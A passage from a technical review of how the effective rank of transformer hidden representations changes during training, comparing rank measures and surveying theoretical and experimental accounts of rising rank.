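# Effective rank of hidden representations during transformer training: does it rise, fall or oscillate?

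## Hidden representations and the measures of effective rank

The effective rank of a transformer's hidden representations is the number of directions that the network's internal vectors use in practice. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every word or word fragment in a text, and each layer revises that vector. In a large model the vector has thousands of entries, so the vectors could vary in thousands of independent ways, but they usually vary a lot along some directions and very little along the rest. A measure of effective rank summarizes this unevenness in one number. It is near 5 if almost all the variation spreads evenly over five directions, and near the number of entries in the vector if the variation spreads evenly over all directions.

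Studies disagree about how effective rank changes during training. Some report a steady rise, as one might expect if a network learns to make more distinctions, and others report a fall, as one might expect if it learns to discard what does not matter. The best-documented language-model runs fit neither pattern. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed two families of openly released models and found a sharp drop in the first steps, then a recovery, then a slower decline. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same sequence in one of those models with a different measure. Some of the disagreement may be real, since the studies follow different networks on different data, but some of it comes from researchers computing different quantities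 under the same name.

### What a transformer computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, picture the network as a row of columns, one per token. At the bottom of each column, the model looks up a starting vector for the token in a table and adds information about the token's position. The vector has d entries, where d is the model's width. The width was 512 in the original transformer of 2017 and is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The vector then passes up through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. At the top, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

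Each layer computes an increment and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it. A hidden representation (also called an activation or a hidden state) is the value of the residual stream for one token after a given layer.

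Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given token, a head computes a short vector called a query, and for that token and every earlier one it computes a key and a value. It scores each key by taking its dot product with the query and dividing by the square root of the key's dimension. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head averages the values with those weights. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix, which brings it up to width d, and adds the result to the stream.

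Short value vectors limit the rank of what each head adds to the stream. In the original transformer, the values had 64 entries and the stream had 512. Whatever the text, a head's contribution to any token is a weighted sum of the 64 rows of its output matrix, so all its contributions lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common sizes and note that two heads can easily add to completely separate subspaces and never interact. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, so the heads of one layer could just fill the stream if their subspaces did not overlap at all. How far heads specialize during training, and whether that affects the rank, is a separate question.

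A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that expands it (from 512 to 2,048 entries in the original design), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to width d. Since the expanded vector is several times wider than the stream, the layer has no built-in limit like the 64 dimensions of a head.

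All these matrices start out as random numbers. At each training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, computes the gradient (how the error would change with a small change in each matrix entry, or weight) and adjusts every weight a little. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step, and saved checkpoints let researchers study training long after it ended. EleutherAI saved them for its Pythia models. Song and colleagues analyzed the 154 checkpoints of one of these models, Pythia-1.4B, which are from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. The close early spacing is useful because a study whose first checkpoint after step 0 came at step 1,000 could miss an early drop in effective rank.

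### From vectors to a spectrum

To measure rank at one checkpoint, a researcher picks a layer, runs the model on some text and collects M hidden representations. Li and colleagues took 15,000 passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and kept only the last token's vector from each passage, mostly from the last layer, because this vector directly determines the next prediction. Song and colleagues kept the tokens of whole documents, up to 16,384 per document, and computed a separate rank for each of 96 documents. The two kinds of sample can give different ranks, but the remaining steps are the same.

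The M vectors go into a table F with M rows and d columns. The researcher then subtracts from each column its average, which is called centring. Without it, the average vector itself counts as a direction of variation, and according to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a paper on how alike the texts of different language models are, it dominates everything else. From the centred table comes the covariance matrix:

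C = FᵀF / M

This is a d × d matrix. Its entry in row j and column k is positive if coordinates j and k tend to go up together, negative if one tends to go up as the other goes down, and zero if they have no linear relation.

The covariance matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue. If one pictures the M vectors as a cloud of points, the eigenvectors are the axes of the cloud, from the longest to the shortest, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its axis. The list of eigenvalues in descending order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on, is the spectrum. Dividing each by the total gives shares that add up to one:

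pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1.9 and 0.1, so 95% of the variance lies along one direction and 5% along the other.

Doubling the length of every vector does not change the shares, so a model whose vectors merely grow during training does not appear to gain rank. Rotating the whole space does not change the shares either, which is appropriate because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

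The textbook rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It is almost useless for real activations. When there are more vectors than dimensions, there is nearly always some variation along every axis, if only from rounding errors, and then the rank equals d at every checkpoint. The cigar above and a perfectly round cloud both have rank two.

One can count only the singular values above a cutoff. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) quotes a common recipe for the cutoff, which multiplies the largest singular value of the table by the table's longer side and by about 10⁻⁷. (A singular value of the centred table is the square root of the product of M and the corresponding eigenvalue. The difference between singular values and eigenvalues matters below.) With 15,000 vectors the cutoff is 0.15% of the largest singular value, and with 150,000 it is 1.5%, so collecting more data could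 by itself change the rank. The count also changes by a whole number whenever a singular value crosses the cutoff, however small the change in that value. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) likewise notes that rank is not a continuous function of the matrix.

### Counting the directions that matter

The alternatives all replace a yes-or-no count with a weighted one. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the one that most studies of neural networks now cite. They came from signal processing, where engineers often adjust parameters until some matrix loses rank, and a quantity that takes only whole values gives the adjustment nothing to follow. Their measure is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

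entropy rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. It is zero if one direction has the whole total and ln k if k directions have equal shares. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, which turns it into a count of directions, 1 in the first case and k in the second. For shares of 95% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.2 and the effective rank is 1.22. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank is at least 1 and at most the exact rank, and that it equals the exact rank only if all the non-zero shares are equal.

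They also interpret the number using a result that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. It concerns R independent random vectors of width d, all with variance split among the axes in the proportions pᵢ. Multiplying one entry from each vector, in every possible combination, gives d to the power R products. Campbell showed that for large R, these products can be approximated with vanishing error from far fewer numbers, about the effective rank to the power R. Each vector therefore contributes on average as many significant coefficients as its effective rank.

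Garrido and colleagues named the same formula RankMe. They worked with image models that learn without labels and wanted a way to choose between training settings that didn't need labels either. In their experiments, a higher RankMe usually went with better accuracy on later tasks. They cautioned that RankMe is suitable only for comparing runs of one method, since rank is not the only thing that affects performance, but later users of the name do not always repeat this caution.

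The participation ratio is the main rival. It squares the sum of the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their squares:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The participation ratio can be read as one over the probability that two units of variance drawn at random come from the same axis. With n equal eigenvalues it is exactly n, and if one of them then shrinks a little, it falls to between n − 1 and n, according to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025). It is also practical because it does not require computing eigenvalues. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives it directly from the entries of the covariance matrix, as the squared trace over the sum of squared entries.

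Stable rank is simpler still. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sampling from large matrices*, used it (under the name numerical rank) to work out how few rows of a huge matrix one can sample and still approximate the whole. It is the total variance divided by the variance along the single largest axis:

stable rank = Σᵢ λᵢ / λ₁ = 1 / p₁

These measures are exponentials of Rényi entropies. Alfréd Rényi generalised entropy by adding an adjustable order, and the higher the order, the more the large shares count. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) uses this family to relate the entropy rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of order 1, to the participation ratio, which is that of order 2. At infinite order only the largest share counts, and the result is the stable rank, as *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) shows. Order 0 gives the exact rank. Rényi entropy never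 increases with the order, so for any spectrum the entropy rank is at least as large as the participation ratio, which is at least as large as the stable rank. A participation ratio of 40 in one paper and an entropy rank of 150 in another may therefore come from identical vectors.

The spectral decay exponent α describes how steeply the eigenvalues fall. Li and colleagues observe that the eigenvalues of language-model activations roughly follow a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−α). On logarithmic axes, such a spectrum is a straight line with slope −α. If α is 0, all directions carry equal variance; the larger α is, the fewer directions hold most of the variance. So α goes up as the ranks go down.

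The power-law exponent has one advantage, which Li and colleagues mention, in that it does not depend on the width of the model. The entropy rank does: for a spectrum with an exponent of 1, it is about 180 at a width of 1,000 and about 277 at a width of 2,000. However, the exponent is only meaningful if the spectrum roughly follows a power law. Garrido and colleagues object that the assumptions behind the exponent do not hold for representations that have collapsed onto a few directions. In training studies, that objection applies to the early drop in rank, where a reliable number would be most useful.

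### One name, two quantities

The entropy rank causes the worst confusion in this literature. Roy and Vetterli defined it for any matrix, using shares computed from the matrix's singular values. A researcher measuring the effective rank of a set of activations must therefore choose which matrix to use.

Garrido and colleagues apply Roy and Vetterli's definition to the table of vectors itself, while Li and colleagues apply it to the covariance matrix. The second use is also legitimate, because a covariance matrix's singular values are its eigenvalues, and some of Roy and Vetterli's own illustrations are covariance matrices. But these eigenvalues are, up to a constant factor, the squares of the singular values of the centred table. Li and colleagues therefore normalise squared values and Garrido and colleagues normalise unsquared ones, yet both call the result RankMe.

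Taking the square root flattens the spectrum. An axis with a hundredth of the leading axis's variance has a tenth of its singular value, so a long tail of weak directions counts for much more in the unsquared version. On the same centred vectors, the unsquared version never gives a lower effective rank than the squared one, and it often gives one many times higher. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), which catalogues many effective ranks, mentions the squared variant as an option. Papers that report a value rarely specify the version in the abstract, so readers have to look for the formula.

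The unsquared version is common in work on language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, apply it to centred activations. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) also applies it to a table of activations, alongside the stable rank. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, cite Roy and Vetterli for the effective ranks they report inside feed-forward layers, and find that larger models have lower rank there relative to their width. None of these values can be compared directly with those of Li and colleagues.

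People can make the same mistake with stable rank, though they do so less often. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the activation matrix, this is the total variance divided by the variance along the top principal component, as above. For the covariance matrix, the same formula squares the eigenvalues, which are already variances, and gives a number much closer to 1.

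### A worked example

Suppose one direction holds 50% of the variance and 500 others hold 0.1% each. The exact rank is 501. The stable rank is one over the largest share, 1 / 0.5 = 2.

The participation ratio is one over the sum of the squared shares of variance. The squared share is 0.25 for the large direction and 0.000001 for each small one, or 0.0005 for all 500. The sum is 0.2505, so the participation ratio is 3.99. The 500 small directions add almost nothing to this sum, although they hold half of the variance.

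The large direction contributes 0.5 × ln 2, about 0.35, to the entropy of the eigenvalues, and the small ones together contribute 0.5 × ln 1,000, about 3.45. The sum is 3.80, so the entropy rank is exp(3.80), about 45.

The entropy rank on singular values is computed from square roots, which are 0.707 for the large direction and 0.0316 for each small one. The small ones add up to 15.8 and the total is 16.5, so the large direction's share falls from 50% to a little over 4%. The entropy is 6.13, and its exponential, the entropy rank, is about 457.

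So the same cloud of points has an effective rank of 2, 4, 45 or 457, depending on the measure. The table below compares its spectrum with two others. One has a larger leading direction and a longer, thinner tail. The other is a power law with exponent 1, which is closer to what researchers see in real models.

| Measure | 50% in one direction, 0.1% in each of 500 | 60% in one direction, 0.04% in each of 1,000 | Power law with exponent 1 over 1,000 directions |
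|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 501 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 2.8 | 34 |
| Entropy rank, eigenvalues | 45 | 31 | 180 |
| Entropy rank, singular values | 457 | 906 | 787 |

If the first two columns of numbers were two checkpoints of one model, with the 50% spectrum earlier and the 60% spectrum later, RankMe would fall by almost a third when computed on eigenvalues but nearly double when computed on singular values. Both results would be valid. The leading direction became more dominant while the remaining variance spread over twice as many directions, and the two versions of RankMe weight those changes differently. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether rank rose or fell even when their models are identical.

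Changing one feature of the original spectrum at a time shows what each measure responds to. The first change is to remove the dominant direction, which leaves 500 directions that share the variance equally. Every measure then equals 500. The stable rank rises from 2, the participation ratio from 4, and the entropy rank on eigenvalues from 45. The entropy rank on singular values rises only from 457, so the dominant direction had little effect on it despite holding half the variance.

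If the dominant direction is restored and the tail is instead reduced to 250 directions holding 0.2% of the variance each, the stable rank stays at 2 and the participation ratio at 4. The entropy rank on eigenvalues falls from 45 to 32, and the one on singular values from 457 to 226. Anyone who tracked only the participation ratio would miss the loss of half the weaker directions.

*Representations Have Trajectories* reports both stable rank and entropy rank because the stable rank mostly reflects how dominant the leading direction is, while the entropy rank reflects how many directions contribute meaningfully. The participation ratio behaves much more like the stable rank than its reputation as a general-purpose dimension count suggests, at least for spectra with one very large eigenvalue. Without such an outlier, the participation ratio and the entropy rank computed on eigenvalues usually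 move together, so the choice between them matters less.

Published estimates of effective rank differ widely depending on the measure and the data. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues find that the residual stream has an effective rank of around 90% of the width, or about 3,700 of 4,096 directions. In eight trained models with widths between 1,536 and 5,120, Song and colleagues find that the participation ratio in the deeper half of the network settles at about 117. These results don't conflict, because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues computed the entropy rank from singular values and pooled 10 million vectors from many texts, while Song and colleagues used the participation ratio, which large eigenvalues dominate, and looked only at variation within a single document.

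All of these measures are linear, meaning that they count the directions in which the cloud of points extends. A cloud that lies on a curved sheet can extend in many directions even though a few coordinates are enough to describe it. Researchers call the number of coordinates needed the cloud's intrinsic dimension.

### Ranks of other matrices

Papers on neural networks also use the phrase "effective rank", with the same formulas, for objects other than activations. Those results provide little evidence about activations unless someone shows how the two are related.

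Weights are the most common case. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) relates the effective rank of the unembedding matrix to task performance in 108 small language models, which have between 4 and 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. It finds that the rank predicts performance but does not determine it. The unembedding matrix consists of weights, so it is the same whatever text the model processes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports the effective rank of the matrices inside each attention head of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The maximum possible value is 64, the head dimension. The average is fairly close to 64, but some heads are well below it, especially in their output matrices.

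*Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) distinguishes the effective rank of a matrix from the effective rank of representations. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines the participation ratio separately for hidden activations and for weight matrices. The two can differ greatly. If a full-rank matrix receives inputs along only one direction, its outputs also lie along only one direction. The outputs of a linear layer cannot have a higher exact rank than its weight matrix. But the layer's outputs are added to the residual stream, so the stream can stay high-rank even if the layer's weights have very low rank.

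Wang and colleagues studied how weights and activations combine in a real model by collecting 10 million activation vectors of each type from Llama-3.1-8B. The combined output of an attention layer had an effective rank of around 60% of the width, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. When they removed the attention output and then restored it one singular direction at a time, 39.1% of the directions recovered 99% of the lost predictive performance. The residual stream needed 96.9%, so the gap is not an artefact of the entropy formula.

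Wang and colleagues then investigated why dimensions were lost. The variance of the attention output along any direction is the product of how much the heads' own results vary along the corresponding direction before the output matrix and how strongly the output matrix scales that direction. Both factors shape the spectrum, but the output matrix accounts for most of the decline in the weakest directions. Their intuitive explanation is that each head contributes a subspace of limited size and these subspaces overlap, so together they cover less than the full width. The weights therefore help to explain the rank of the activations here, but the team could show this only by measuring both.

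Gradients and weight changes also have ranks. For a single token, the gradient of the error with respect to a weight matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. A batch's gradient is the sum of these products, so its rank can be as high as the number of tokens in the batch, up to the size of the matrix. The total weight change accumulates over many batches. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares several ways of further training an already trained model by the effective rank of the total change in each weight matrix. A low rank here means that the extra training changed the matrix along few directions, but the activations may still vary along as many directions as before.

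Attention patterns are the easiest object to confuse with the activations, because both depend on the text. For a passage of N tokens, a head's attention pattern is an N × N table in which each row lists the weights that one token gives to itself and to the tokens before it. The table's size does not depend on the model's width. Its exact rank is always N, because every entry above the diagonal is zero and every entry on the diagonal is positive, so the exact rank is even less informative here than it is for the activations. Its effective rank, however, can be very close to one. If every token puts nearly all its weight on the first token of the passage, the rows are nearly identical, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token. The residual stream can still have a high rank then, if the tokens' vectors differed enough beforehand.

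## The view that rank rises during training

The case for a steady rise starts from theory. Researchers can solve the training equations for simplified networks that begin with very small weights, and in the solutions the network learns one direction at a time, with a pause before each new one. Because these networks are simplified and most of the results are about weights, the case also depends on whether real networks learn this way and whether their activations show it.

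### One direction at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, whose output is y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two matrices is different because the gradient for each depends on the other. The learning curves have long plateaus and sudden drops, like those of nonlinear networks.

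Suppose the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Everything the network can learn is then in the table of correlations between inputs and outputs, which splits into modes. Each mode pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength s. Let u be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, from near 0 up to s. If the modes do not interfere with one another and the two layers start out balanced, then

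τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one over the learning rate. While u is tiny it grows exponentially, and the growth stops as u approaches s. A mode is half learned after a time of about (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀), where u₀ is its starting value, so the network learns strong modes first.

Take two modes of strength 2 and 1, both starting at one millionth. In this network the variance of the hidden representation along each mode is simply u, which makes it possible to calculate an effective rank for the activations:

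| Time | Stronger mode | Weaker mode | Participation ratio of the hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.00 |
| 4.2τ | 1.8 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| 6.9τ | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.47 |
| End of training | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.80 |

The participation ratio starts at 2 because it doesn't depend on overall size, so two equally negligible directions count as two. It falls to 1 when the first mode grows and climbs when the second follows. In this theory, the number of directions that have grown to a noticeable size rises steadily, but the effective rank that researchers compute falls before it rises.

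The plateaus are saddle points, settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the error could still fall in some direction. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the precise version for linear networks. Between learning one mode and the next, the network's prediction is the target matrix with only its strongest few modes kept, and this truncated matrix is a saddle. The time spent near each saddle is proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial weight size, while the move to the next saddle takes a fixed time. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle learning.

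Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend this account beyond linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They prove that wherever a narrow network would stop learning, a wider network of the same type has a matching point with zero gradient. Training can then pass from a solution that needs one unit to a solution that needs two, and so on. Each step adds rank in a linear network and an attention head in a simplified attention model. Their detailed analysis of the path covers two-layer networks.

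*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that, along the optimal escape direction from the first saddle, the largest singular value of the weight matrix at layer ℓ exceeds every other by a factor of at least ℓ to the power ¼. At layer 16 the guaranteed factor is 2, which is only a weak bias toward rank one. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) listed proving the whole sequence of saddles for deeper networks in general as an open problem.

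### Stepwise growth in image representations

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, measured the representations directly. They studied networks that learn from images without labels. Such a network receives two crops of one picture, and training pushes it to produce similar output vectors (embeddings) for both while keeping the embeddings varied across pictures. For a linear network and a simplified form of one such training loss, Barlow Twins, the error reduces to

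loss = Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ)²

where λⱼ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between the two sets of embeddings. Starting from tiny weights, each eigenvalue stays near 0 until a critical time and then jumps to 1. In a simulation with 500 pictures, ten output dimensions and initial weights of around 10⁻⁷, the loss matched the prediction closely, starting at about 10 and dropping by 1 each time the embeddings gained a dimension.

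They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with three different losses. From small initial weights, the embeddings again gained dimensions one by one. The rank of the hidden representations several layers earlier rose in steps at the same moments, although the theory had not covered hidden representations. With the usual initialization and learning rate, the eigenvalues still moved from a low band to a high band during training, though for two of the losses they may have moved a few at a time.

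This is good evidence that activations can gain rank in steps, but the loss used here directly encourages this. It reaches zero only when every eigenvalue equals 1, meaning the embeddings fill all their dimensions. Simon and colleagues attribute the steps to the self-supervised loss, not to the depth of the network. A language model's loss only rewards predicting the next token, so a rise in the rank of its representations would need another explanation.

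### Gradual rank increase in transformers

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, extended the argument to transformers under two strong assumptions. The first is that the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention head are diagonal. If only the attention weights are trained, the network's output then depends on them only through products uᵢvᵢ, where one factor comes from a key or value matrix and the other from the matching query or output matrix. The second assumption is that all these diagonal entries start at about size α, and the theorem describes what happens as α goes to zero.

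The mechanism is a race. For each pair, uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays constant throughout training, so a single number, wᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ, is enough to follow the pair. It obeys

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ measures how much the error would fall if the product uᵢvᵢ grew. Near the start, gᵢ hardly changes, so wᵢ grows exponentially at its own rate. If α is one millionth and two pairs grow at rates 2 and 1, the second has reached only one thousandth when the first reaches 1. The first pair then settles quickly at a new stationary point, which changes all the rates, and the race starts again among the rest.

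Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that training proceeds in stages, each lasting a time proportional to log(1/α), and that each stage adds at most one non-negligible product uᵢvᵢ. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero entries, so at most one head across all layers gains rank in each stage. Its rank rises by at most one, in either the product of its key and query matrices or the product of its value and output matrices.

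Because the theorem says "at most", it limits how fast the rank can rise but does not prove that the rank never falls. An entry can shrink back to zero, and the proof has a special condition for that case. The theorem also assumes that no two entries arrive at the same moment, that every stationary point is a strict local minimum, and that small disturbances do not change where a stage ends. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the last two assumptions in a toy model with one head. They also point out that the theory does not cover losses with exponential tails, because the weights may grow forever. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, has such a tail.

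In their experiments, they dropped these restrictions and trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, using full matrices, default initialization, cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer. Since the initial weights were no longer negligible, they subtracted these weights and measured the stable rank of the change in the key-query and value-output products. This rank rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. The growth was clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

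The change in weights is zero at the start of training, so its rank has to rise. How gradually it rises is a real finding, but it does not mean that the full weight matrix gains rank, because the initial matrix is random and already has a high rank. Boix-Adserà and colleagues make the same point, citing earlier work that found that the trained weights of transformers are not low-rank.

### A linear transformer that learns from its context

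Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved a different simplified transformer exactly. It has one layer, one attention head and no softmax. Its task is in-context learning, which means learning a rule from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contains pairs of vectors (x, y) that follow an unknown linear rule, plus a new x, and the model must predict the matching y.

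They assumed that the rules and the input covariance share the same eigenvectors. The dynamics then split into independent modes, one per eigenvector, and each follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues. The time to learn a mode scales as 1/s², where s is now the variance of the inputs along that direction. A direction with three times the variance of another is therefore learned in roughly a ninth of the time. In the earlier network, a mode three times as strong is learned in a third of the time, so the stages should be further apart here.

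The effective rank of the weight matrices (the entropy rank of their singular values) first dips, then recovers as the weaker modes catch up, as in the two-mode table above. Mainali and Teixeira looked for the same pattern in ordinary softmax transformers with one to four attention layers and no feed-forward layers. To make later modes visible, they used a modified effective rank that leaves out the leading singular values one by one. In models with two or more layers, effective rank dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, especially in the key-query matrices. In the one-layer model, which failed to learn in context, the effective rank of the value-output matrix rose throughout training.

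That fits poorly with the simplest version of the rising view. Here the steady rise occurs in the model that did not learn the skill, though with so few models this is only a correlation. Mainali and Teixeira suggest that the rise might reflect noise fitting. But the theory of one-at-a-time learning predicts a dip in scale-free measures of rank, so a dip is not evidence against it.

### From weights to activations

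The rank of a layer's activations can even fall while the rank of its weights rises. Suppose a layer receives vectors with two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 0.01. Early in training, let the weight matrix be

W = [0.1, 0; 0, 1]

with rows separated by the semicolon. Its singular values are 1 and 0.1, so its stable rank is 1.01. The layer shrinks the strong coordinate and keeps the weak one, so both outputs have variance 0.01 and the stable rank of the activations is 2. Now let training turn W into the identity matrix. The stable rank of the weights goes up to 2, but the outputs have variances of 1 and 0.01, and the stable rank of the activations falls to 1.01.

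The same can happen in the residual stream. Suppose the stream x has two uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and a layer adds Wx to it. While W is zero, the stable rank of the stream is 2. If the layer learns one direction and W becomes [3, 0; 0, 0], the first coordinate becomes four times as large and its variance rises to 16. The rank of W has risen from 0 to 1, while the stable rank of the stream has fallen to 17/16, about 1.06. If the layer then learns the second direction and W becomes [3, 0; 0, 3], the stable rank returns to 2.

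Weights can therefore gain rank as Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe while activations lose rank and then regain it. This is compatible with the drop and recovery in language models but does not show that the drop has this cause. Determining how the rank of representations changes requires measuring it directly.

### A vision transformer measured at every epoch

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, did so for ViT-Small/16, a transformer that processes images. It splits a 224 × 224-pixel image into 196 patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a CLS token, whose final vector goes to the classifier. Each token's vector has 384 entries and passes through twelve blocks. Kapil and Upla trained the model for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of the ImageNet photo collection. After each epoch they ran it on the same 1,000 validation images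 and computed the entropy rank from the covariance eigenvalues of the resulting 197,000 vectors per layer.

The effective rank rose at nearly all layers between initialization and epoch 100. It rose most in the final CLS vector and was comparatively stable in the patch and position embeddings at the bottom of the network. Kapil and Upla plot the ranks without giving values, so the direction of the change is much clearer than its size. The maximum possible rank is 384. The entropy of the spectrum, which is the logarithm of this effective rank, rose quickly at first in most layers and more slowly later.

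This is stronger than most evidence for a rise. The images stayed the same, so the change must come from the model. The participation ratio and the stable rank (the version that squares the covariance eigenvalues) also rose, and the share of variance along the leading direction fell. The choice of measure can reverse a trend, but this agreement makes that an unlikely explanation here.

The result still comes from one model, one dataset and one training recipe. It shows that the activations of a transformer can gain rank over a full training run, but not that they usually do, and it is weak evidence about language models, which have a different task and much more data. The rank could also drop and recover before the first measurement. Li and colleagues saw the rank of language models drop within the first steps of training, whereas an epoch here is several hundred steps or more at common batch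 sizes, since ImageNet-100 has roughly 130,000 training images.

Kapil and Upla suggest, without testing, that rank may rise because tokens become easier to tell apart, because the network learns more meaningful features, or because the same information spreads over less redundant coordinates. The first explanation does not require the network to learn new directions one at a time, since vectors pooled from all patches can gain rank when patches within one image diverge.

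### Are real networks small enough at the start?

The theory requires weight matrices whose overall strength starts near zero, and the usual initializations are not small by that standard. In a matrix of width 4,096, a common choice gives each weight a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Saxe and colleagues note that a matrix with this scaling preserves the length of a typical vector, because the effects of thousands of small weights add up. The simulations with clean steps started much smaller, with matrix strengths like 10⁻⁶ or individual weights of 10⁻⁷.

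If the two modes from the earlier table start at 0.1 instead of one millionth, the weaker one is already 59% learned when the stronger one reaches 90%. The participation ratio dips only to about 1.56 before rising to 1.8. The modes are still learned in order, but their learning overlaps. Experiments with realistic settings show a similar pattern. Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied the initial scale of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found low-rank, incremental changes at every scale, including the default, with a stronger effect at smaller scales.

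The data also affect whether the steps are visible. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on a task with three patterns of differing importance and found three separate stages. The stages overlapped when the patterns were closer in importance, and two of the three coincided when the patterns were equally important. Natural language presumably contains many patterns of similar strength, in which case even a network that follows the theory would produce a smooth curve. The absence of visible steps therefore does not rule out the theory, but the theory is hard to test on a language model because a smooth rise has many other possible explanations.

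A more basic objection is that starting with a simple representation may not always work. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, considered a task where the answer is the product of k unknown coordinates out of D, each +1 or −1. A network that has identified these coordinates needs only about k neurons. To find them from noisy gradients, an idealized learner must start with many more dimensions, and for a fixed noise level the number it needs grows at least as fast as D to the power k − 2. With k = 4, doubling D quadruples that minimum. On such a task, the representation would naturally start with many dimensions and end with few. The result is a lower bound for two-layer networks, and nobody knows how much of language learning resembles this kind of search.

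Finally, the one-at-a-time order depends on the optimizer. The theory describes plain gradient descent, but many developers now use Muon, which rescales each update so that all its directions have equal size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that in linear networks a simplified Muon learns all modes at the same time and speed, so it skips the saddles. In a small task whose true solution has rank 4, they found that stochastic gradient descent ended with a hidden weight matrix of about rank 4, while simplified Muon ended with one of much higher effective rank. With simplified Muon, both modes in the two-mode example would grow together until the weaker one was complete, and then the stronger one would continue alone. The participation ratio would stay at 2 and then fall to 1.8, without ever rising.

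## The view that rank falls during training

Rank may fall during training because a network learns to discard information its task doesn't require. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ten categories must ignore lighting, pose and background, so one would expect its last layers to drop the directions that represent them. Researchers call this compression, a word they use for three changes that can occur separately.

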